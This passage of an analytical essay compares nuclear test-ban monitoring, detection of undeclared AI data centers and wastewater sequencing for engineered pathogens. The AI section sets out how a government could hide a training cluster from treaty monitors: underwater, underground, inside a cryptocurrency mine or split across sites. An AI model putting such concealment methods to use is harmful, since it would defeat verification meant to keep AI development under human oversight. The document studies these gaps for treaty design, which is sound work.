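Stations in other countries provide the main protection when a country supplies no data of its own. North Korea hosts no IMS stations, but the network still detected all six of its declared tests. Russia likewise couldn't stop a Norwegian station from recording the sound of the Nyonoksa explosion.

This protection is much weaker for radioactive material, which travels with the wind. NORSAR's station on Spitsbergen was upwind and detected nothing unusual. In the simulation, the plume first reached an IMS station outside Russia on 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then, ten days after the explosion, barium-140 would still have had more than half its radioactivity, but strontium-91, another of the four isotopes in Roshydromet's report, would have fallen to about one part in 30 million. A sample from a foreign station therefore could not fully replace an early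 one from Dubna or Kirov.

A host could also keep a station running and send false data. The network uses digital signatures to guard against this:

1. Equipment at the station condenses each block of data into a short number, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The equipment combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature.
3. Vienna uses a matching public key to check that the signature belongs to the data.

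A valid signature shows that the data came from someone holding that station's key and nobody altered them on the way, even if they arrive two weeks late. It doesn't show that the sensor measured the right thing. If an operator filtered the air before it reached the detector, the signature would still be valid. Signatures also can't make a host send data, which was the problem in 2019.

The other safeguard is that people notice when transmissions stop. In *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019), the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis calls "making guilty parties act guilty" an underappreciated part of verification. But one station going offline is weak evidence, because with 73 certified radionuclide stations and 95.5% data availability, about three would be off at any time for ordinary reasons. Russia attracted attention because five stations stopped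 within days. A more patient government could let an important station break down every few months, so that few people would be suspicious when it failed at a convenient moment.

### From an alarm to an inspection

The CTBTO supplies the data, and governments judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test will be able to ask the suspected state for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. An inspection will need the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, compared with the two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, needed for most other matters of substance. But 22 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

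Inspectors may search at most 1,000 square kilometers. A circle of that area is about 36 kilometers across, so one centered on either of Floyd's two locations for the 2020 events near Lop Nur would not reach the other, about 59 kilometers away. Inspectors may only establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and gather facts that might identify who was responsible, so other governments couldn't have used an inspection to investigate the missile at Nyonoksa.

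The CTBTO's field exercise in Namibia rehearses this process. It is the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and is due to end on 20 November 2026, according to Africanews. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025), the exercise tests field operations, inspection techniques, data management and logistics, and requires transporting around 150 tonnes of equipment. Floyd told Chernenko that the organizers had placed evidence in the desert for the inspectors to find, without using nuclear material. One team plays the inspectors, while others play the inspected state and the governments that requested the inspection. Russian experts are taking part.

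Before the exercise, the CTBTO had been working on gaps in its inspection techniques, including the measurement of argon-37. This radioactive gas forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Its 35-day half-life gives inspectors some time to reach the site.

The CTBTO has not yet published results. Outside evaluators will be able to judge how well the teams and equipment worked, but they can't learn much about how a hostile government would behave, because experts are playing that role and Namibia invited them all.

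### What the network costs and who pays

The CTBTO's approved budget for 2025 was $139.31 million. That is about $413,000 for each of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, including headquarters costs. The signatories pay most of it in shares based on the United Nations' scale of assessments, so larger and richer economies contribute more. Some governments also make voluntary contributions. The United States, for example, has donated software for the data center.

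Host countries are responsible for the running costs of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, although the CTBTO pays to transmit and authenticate their data. These stations had the lowest average data availability of any station type in 2024, and tight national budgets may be part of the reason.

Much of the equipment is also getting old. The CTBTO warns in its annual report that the network can't keep relying on equipment past its useful life, yet in late 2025 the member states adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027. If prices rose by 3% a year, the same amount would buy about 6% less in 2027 than in 2025. A station that fails because its parts have worn out leaves the same gap in the data as one a government has switched off, but attracts much less attention.

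### Russia's reversal and the US threat to test

Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023, saying it needed parity with the United States, which had never ratified. Russia had withheld data in 2019, while its ratification was in force, but it has kept its stations running since revoking it, and Floyd told Chernenko that their data still reach Vienna. One episode can't establish a rule, but whether the data could reveal a secret seems to matter more to Russia than its formal commitment to the treaty.

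At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant large explosions or very small ones like those US officials accuse other countries of hiding. He also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. Ryabkov replied that Russia would resume tests only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

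Neither the United States nor Russia had openly carried out a nuclear test by September 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still warned that any resumption could trigger "reciprocal tests and an arms race", The Korea Times reported.

### Detection without enforcement

The network can do little about a government willing to test openly. North Korea carried out five more tests after its first, despite UN sanctions. The treaty's penalties would also be limited, even after it enters into force. Members could suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

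The network has more influence over governments that want others to believe they are complying. Such a government has to give up testing or keep its tests small and well hidden. The data can also protect a government from a false accusation, as they did when analysts identified the Iranian tremors of 2024 as natural.

Floyd writes that the network "does not ask the world to trust". That is largely true of seismic data, because seismic waves cross borders without anyone's permission. It is much less true of air samples that only the host country can supply, and it isn't true of explosions below the detection threshold. When Trump called for new US tests, he also made accusations that the network's data haven't confirmed and, for the smallest explosions, couldn't rule out. The gap below the threshold can therefore weaken the ban even if nobody is using it to cheat.

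## Finding undeclared AI data centers

No international agreement yet limits the size of the AI models anyone may train. If governments reached one, the obvious way to cheat would be to use an undeclared data center, which is a facility that has enough AI chips to fall under the agreement but is hidden from monitors by its owner. Among AI-enabled threats, this is the most similar to a secret nuclear test, because it requires an industrial plant that heats its surroundings. The comparison works well for the largest facilities but less well for smaller ones that would still matter.

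### Power in, heat out

Training a large AI model requires running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Analysts measure the computing capacity of such a cluster in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the operator must remove continuously.

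A large AI cluster needs a building, a high-capacity power connection, rows of cooling machinery, and deliveries of chips and other specialized parts. Training a model there inevitably produces heat, just as an underground nuclear explosion shakes the surrounding rock. But seismic waves cross continents, while waste heat dissipates within a short distance, so a few hundred fixed stations would not detect it. Monitors have to look at the right place, usually from orbit.

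Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a new building could be visible for a year or more before its chips start running.

### Satellite photographs

*Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, but seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

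Such photographs can show that a claim about a known site is false or premature. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steel was only nearing completion around August. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, but the proposed permits covered only 15.

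Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation considers optical images poorly suited to it, partly because many data center buildings look generic. Searching with them would also be expensive, since commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer. A single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost at least $144 million, slightly more than the CTBTO's 2025 budget.

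A sensible way to search would be to start with free satellite images at ten-meter resolution, which show freshly cleared land, and buy sharper ones only for suspicious places. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi in roughly this way, after news reports had named the county. Its analysts looked for cleared land, then compared the new buildings with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. This would not have worked if Amazon had put its chips in an old factory.

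### How Epoch AI estimates computing capacity

Once Epoch AI has located a data center, it estimates the computing capacity in three steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans.
2. They divide the total by an overhead factor, because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. This gives the power available to the computing equipment.
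3. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server consume.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the usual industry conversion.

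Few estimates are likely to come that close. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

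*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's own newer estimate is that its survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Neither figure measures what share of undeclared data centers could be detected. The survey is weighted toward large sites, most of them in the United States, and an intelligence agency could presumably find many that it leaves out. But few of the owners in the survey were trying to hide their sites.

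### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single test of Joshua Clymer's 2025 data center classifier. They report that it recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

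This is weak evidence that the limit is 10 MW specifically. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a limit of 4 MW just as well. A perfect score above the limit also means less when it comes from few sites. With ten sites, a classifier that misses one in five would still have an 11% chance of finding them all.

False alarms also matter, and a detection rate doesn't measure them. If a country had a million commercial and industrial buildings and 0.1% of the harmless ones looked like data centers, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads. A sample of known data centers, like North Korea's declared tests, also can't show how many hidden ones a method would miss.

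Cooling equipment provides the better argument for a detection limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of large towers beside a small building therefore looks odd. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole cluster fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

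Detection therefore probably gets harder gradually between 10 MW and 1 MW. Even above 10 MW, some data centers are hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but an owner who cared more about secrecy than efficiency might keep using it.

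The amount of computing a megawatt can support also changes over time. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s implies that a 10 MW site could run only about 7,700 of them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 8,400 per 10 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for 2028, or about 23,000 per 10 MW. If the satellite detection limit stays the same in megawatts, a cluster just below it would then have nearly three times the computing capacity of one just below it now.

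### Warm roofs and flat loads

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use, which ordinary photographs do not. AI chips run day and night, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within an unusually narrow temperature range. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels 3.5 meters wide. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to show heat from roofs, cooling units and substations. But bakeries, cold stores and other plants that run continuously can also have warm roofs, and clouds block the view.

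Electricity records can also help identify data centers, whose demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest with a capacity of up to 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Monitors would also need the utility to hand over its records, and a data center powered by its owner's gas turbine would not appear in them.

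Koopmanschap and Barten use 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Inspectors would need to make five or six visits a day to cover 1,325 sites in a year of 250 working days, and 120 a day to cover 30,000.

Large data centers, like medical isotope plants, are few enough that monitors can list the harmless ones and concentrate on the rest, but there are too many small data centers to do this. The estimates also cover only buildings labeled as data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses have a steady power demand of around 0.1 MW.

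Checking both a building's appearance and its power use helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Intercepting network traffic is of limited help. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data while training a model, but if they are all in one data center, this traffic never leaves the building. The owner can also disconnect the cluster from the internet.

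### A regulated training run in a month

A cluster near the detection limit is large enough to matter. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of this. Ten thousand of them then deliver

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

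The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster would reach that total in

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. At the same 40% utilization, the run would take about 15 days.

An international agreement might set a different limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, which varies by proposal from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach these limits, under the same assumptions as the 29-day example.

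| H100s | Typical cooling | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units, as on a hotel | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Many large cooling units | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites are reasonably well suited to checking a limit of 10²⁷ computing operations. A violator with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that limit, and one with 100,000 would have to hide a very large facility. With a limit of 10²⁴, a cluster that looks like a hotel in satellite images could break the agreement in a month. A stricter limit prohibits more but is harder to check. One proposal would extend monitoring to groups of just 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

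### Hiding a cluster under the sea

An underwater data center could release its heat into cold seawater, where no camera would see it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would have difficulty finding hidden clusters underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 steel capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

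Nobody has built an underwater data center close to the size of the hypothetical cluster. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, about a thousandth of what the cluster needs. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers, and its partly submerged site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

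Maintenance would be the main difficulty for an undersea data center, rather than power or cooling, since undersea cables already carry a gigawatt or more. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging a connector or cleaning an optical fiber by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A government could install many spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect it to lose a lot of time and money.

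Whether satellites could pick up the heat depends mostly on the current. As a rough estimate,

warming = heat released per second / (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width × depth of the warmed layer)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 meters wide and warms a layer of water 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters per second limits the warming to 0.3°C. The sea surface naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, a similar calculation gives a rise of 0.7°C to 2.4°C for 150 MW, which satellites might well detect. Someone hiding a cluster would therefore avoid lakes and sheltered bays.

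Sound is somewhat more promising. The transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But a country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometers from the coast, so the sensor would usually have to be inside it. The IMS's underwater microphones probably wouldn't help, because a cluster at a depth of 35 meters would send little sound into the deep layer where they hang. Ships' generators, offshore platforms and wind farms also hum at these frequencies. To distinguish a cluster from these other sources, monitors would probably need to image the seabed with sonar, which the host country could easily notice.

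The best chance of finding an undersea data center is to track the ships that lay its cables. Only about 60 vessels in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large cluster needs. They normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transponder. The capsules that hold the computers would also have to come from one of a small number of shipyards. Tracking fails if the owner laid the cable before the agreement began or can pass the work off as wind farm construction. Even then, repair ships would keep returning to the same spot, which could reveal the site.

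All of these estimates are for a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. One a tenth that size would be harder to detect by any of the three methods and would need repairs less often. The argument that the sea is a poor hiding place is therefore weaker for these smaller data centers, which satellites already struggle to detect on land.

### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues still consider land the easier option. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can walk up to a broken machine, and the digging can pass for mining or civil works. An ordinary-looking industrial building is even easier, since the chips can arrive by truck and the people working there don't raise suspicion.

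Geophysical sensors are the main way to detect something underground. They can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from compressors and fans. But they have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. The sensors may also fail to distinguish a data center from other underground facilities, and an owner can mount the machinery on dampers to reduce vibration.

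A large underground cavity can muffle a nuclear test, but a cavern hides an AI cluster less completely because the cluster releases heat for as long as it runs. The owner can still make that heat hard to notice. A 10 MW cluster that released all its heat into a river flowing at 10 cubic meters per second would warm the water by only about a quarter of a degree Celsius.

An even simpler way to hide a cluster is to put it at a site that already uses a lot of power. At a 500 MW cryptocurrency mine, 10 MW of AI chips would account for 2% of the demand, and the site would already have the fans, the substation and the constant load. Satellite images and electricity records usually fail independently, but here they would fail together because both would match what the owner had declared.

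Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. That seems about right, but nobody has much evidence. There is no public record of a government trying to hide a large AI cluster from monitors who were looking for it.

### Capacity is not use

A nuclear explosion is itself the prohibited act, so detecting one proves a violation. Finding a data center shows only that somebody could train a large model there. The same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and the building looks the same from above. Epoch AI describes the identity of the user as speculative even for a site as well known as Google's in Omaha.

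Training can cause distinctive jumps in a data center's power demand because thousands of chips start and stop together. During Llama 3's training, these sudden jumps reached tens of megawatts. A monitor with access to the power supply could look for them, but Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could smooth them out at little cost, for example by adding servers to the run gradually. To determine reliably what the chips are doing, monitors would need access to the site.

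The amount of computing that a given ability requires is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut it about threefold each year, while the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both rates held, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall almost fivefold a year. A training run that takes 100 MW today would then take 10 MW in about a year and a half. The yield of a useful nuclear test doesn't shrink like this. The same progress helps those with the most chips, so models trained on a small hidden cluster might stay well behind the best ones. This is reassuring only if the danger comes from the most capable models of the day and not from any model above a fixed level of ability.

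Finally, a cheat can split a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and a power draw of about 6 MW. They think a government could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more than a run at one site. The main technical obstacle is the amount of data the sites have to exchange, which is shrinking. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train models across separate data centers with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

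Dividing the work among sites makes it harder to hide. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, monitors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The sites would also have to communicate with each other, whereas a single cluster could be cut off from the internet. But the 88% figure is too high if every site uses the same disguise, because the chances of discovery are then not independent. Finding one 6 MW site also wouldn't reveal the other 19.

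### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips and treating the search for secret data centers as a supplement. Chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the advanced circuits, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. A nuclear tester, by contrast, doesn't depend on a handful of foreign suppliers who could report every sale.

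Under such a system, inspectors would register each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery until it was running in a monitored data center. They could then return to count the chips or install cameras. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production as a last resort. The size of a data center matters much less for chip tracking than for satellite detection, because a missing chip leaves the same gap in the register whether it goes to a large cluster or a small one.

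A chip might also help prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The key is the weak point, as it is for the digital signatures on the IMS's data. Someone who extracted it could have another device answer from the declared location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government.

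Like the test-ban network, chip tracking follows objects instead of people. Unlike seismology, it depends on cooperation, because a chip register is only as accurate as the information that factories and governments enter.

The register also starts out incomplete. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further investigation could account for much of the rest and leave about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a hidden cluster could be larger, because a known owner can still move chips to an unknown place and a government could take over chips that belong to a company on its territory. Even a million missing chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

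Satellites, electricity records and informants would matter most at the start of an agreement, while inspectors were still looking for chips sold years earlier. If inspectors found nearly all of those chips, and no new ones leaked from the supply chain, a violator would have few left to put in a hidden data center. They would be most likely to miss chips in small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, but if developers learned to train dangerous models on those cards, monitors would have to track a product that people buy for their homes.

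## Finding engineered pathogens in air and wastewater

A laboratory that makes viruses can fit in a few ordinary rooms, and it gives off no unusual heat that a satellite could detect. Monitors therefore look for the pathogen after it has left the laboratory, in air, sewage and samples from travelers. This can give a government days or weeks of extra warning, but the pathogen has usually infected people by the time it is detected.

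### How much AI helps

AI matters here because a chatbot could give an untrained person some of the help they would otherwise need from an expert. In studies from 2025 and 2026, chatbots helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer but made no clear difference in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI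 made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or lowering it.

By contrast, in a study discussed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer tasks as novices with only the internet.

Poor manual skill explains only part of the difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND reviewed the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reported. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models but much less so about current ones.

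### Sequencing everything in the water

Health agencies usually test for pathogens they already know, and someone designing a weapon could change the stretches of DNA that those tests look for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory began in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an attempt to get around this problem. Its founding proposal, the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), was to read all the genetic material in sewage and rivers:

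1. Collectors filter the water and extract DNA and RNA from it.
2. A machine sequences a huge random selection of the fragments, whatever organism they come from. This is metagenomic sequencing, and the sequence of one fragment is a "read".
3. Software cuts the reads into overlapping pieces of 30 to 40 genetic letters, known as k-mers, and counts each one.
4. The software compares the counts with earlier samples from the same site and picks out k-mers whose share is growing exponentially.
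5. It joins overlapping k-mers into longer sequences, from which analysts can work out what the organism is. Other sites can then look for it with more sensitive tests.

A virus needs genetic material and must spread to cause a pandemic, so its share of the sequenced fragments has to grow, much as a nuclear explosion has to release energy. But the consortium went too far in claiming that its system could "reliably detect any and all" such threats within days or weeks. Whether the system detects a virus that quickly depends on how much of the virus reaches the water and how many fragments the machine reads.

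Ordinary winter viruses also spread exponentially for part of every year, and chance alone can make some k-mers appear to be growing. If software tested a billion different k-mers and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms per sample. K-mers from the same genome rise together, so analysts can discard many of the flagged k-mers that rise alone.

SecureBio now runs the project as SecureBio Detection. By early 2025 the team had built a tool that tracks the growth of viruses with known genomes, according to *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025). Tracking known genomes is easier than searching for growth in arbitrary sequences, but it could miss a virus unlike any in the database, which was the original worry.

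Another approach is to look for signs of engineering, such as two sequences side by side that never adjoin in nature. This could work on a single sample, without waiting for growth, but a read has to cross the join. A pair of ordinary short reads covers about 300 letters, or 1% of a coronavirus genome, so analysts would need about 100 such pairs from the virus to expect one across a particular join. Longer reads would cross it more often, but they cost about $300 per billion letters, compared with $3 for short reads, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). This approach would miss a rebuilt natural virus, or one with only small changes, because neither would contain such a join.

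### How many people are infected before an alarm

In SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, the team describes a way to estimate how early sequencing would catch an outbreak. It uses a quantity called RA(1%), the fraction of all reads that come from a pathogen when 1% of people have it. Taking that as 1% newly infected in the past week,

expected pathogen reads = total reads × RA(1%) × (share newly infected / 1%)

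SecureBio and its partners typically sequence about a billion pairs of reads per sample, counted here as a billion reads, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. The pathogen's share is tiny because most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses there infect bacteria instead of people, as *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains. Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million, an assumed value. With 1% of people newly infected, the sample would contain

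10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 100 pathogen reads

Suppose also that an alarm requires ten reads, since one or two could be contamination. The sample would then contain ten reads when 0.1% of people had caught the virus in the past week. If new infections had been doubling every week, about as many people would have caught it in all the earlier weeks combined. In total, around 0.2% would have been infected, or 2,000 people in a city of a million.

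The table repeats the calculation for other values of RA(1%). The last column gives the cost per sample of sequencing enough to reach ten reads when 0.1% of people are newly infected, assuming 300 letters per read pair and $3 per billion letters.

| RA(1%) | Newly infected that week | Infected so far | Cost to reach ten reads at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | $90 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | $900 |
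| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 2% | $9,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10% | 20% | $90,000 |

The same system could therefore work very well for one virus and be nearly useless for another. Viruses that infect the gut tend to be easier to find in sewage than those that infect the lungs, and nobody can know in advance which kind an attacker would choose. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because a sample expected to contain ten reads will contain at least ten only about half the time. For a 95% chance of at least ten, the expected number must be 16.

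Processing samples also takes time. As of March 2026, the SecureBio network's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials was seven days. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow fivefold in that time. SecureBio sees a way to cut the delay to five days, or to three with much more investment. Cutting it from seven days to three would help about as much as sequencing 2.5 times as many fragments.

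### What the pilots have found

The network is called CASPER, short for the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. Between December 2023 and December 2025 it collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in the United States, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The sites serve about 13 million people, roughly 4% of the US population. The network could detect an outbreak that began elsewhere only after it spread to an area served by one of these sites.

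By March 2026 CASPER had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in a sewer system serving more than a million people. By the formula above, with RA(1%) at one in ten million, one case in a million would produce an average of 0.01 reads, so about one sample in 100 would detect it. Either measles is much easier to detect than this estimate suggests or the detection was lucky. SecureBio acknowledges that judging the network's performance would require knowing how many cases it missed. Judging the test-ban network by North Korea's declared tests has the same problem.

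One way to measure sensitivity is to put a known amount of material into the sewer. The consortium wanted "red teams" to do this secretly at every site, with rewards for collectors who detected the material. But when the project tested genetic tracers, it concluded that untargeted sequencing would need prohibitively large amounts of them. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, flushed ten trillion bacteria of a harmless strain down a toilet in a catchment of 36,000 people, or about 280 million per resident.

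Sequencing is cheap at the pilot's scale. At $900 a sample, testing all 27 sites every week would cost about $1.3 million a year, not counting staff, transport and analysis. The 2021 proposal was much larger. The consortium estimated that a first American system covering 328 ports of entry and 378 river basins would cost $700 million a year, and that a full one with all major towns and most international airports would cost $5 billion to $15 billion. Even the first system would cost five times the CTBTO's 2025 budget, although sequencing prices have tended to fall quickly.

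Better samples could save some of this money. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes SecureBio's work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the company Ginkgo on sewage from aircraft toilets. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads than in city sewage. A tenfold larger share helps as much as ten times the sequencing. Aircraft sewage also comes from travelers, the people most likely to carry a virus between continents. In Boston, SecureBio has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs, which it pools before sequencing.

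Other countries are starting to build similar systems. Britain's health security agency, UKHSA, is spending £3 million on PRISM, a program that can test one sample for many pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). There is no worldwide equivalent of the IMS. The nearest thing may be a day of coordinated sampling on 31 March 2027, which more than 31 countries have signed up for, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh researchers lead project using wastewater to detect future pandemics*.

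Sewage protects privacy because it mixes material from many people. The consortium argued that this prevents anyone from picking out one person's genome. The protection weakens as the catchment shrinks, and UKHSA plans to extend its sampling to hospitals and transport hubs. A measles detection in an aircraft's wastewater, for example, narrows the possible sources to 200 passengers, compared with a million people for a city's sewage.

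### BioWatch and the harmless relatives

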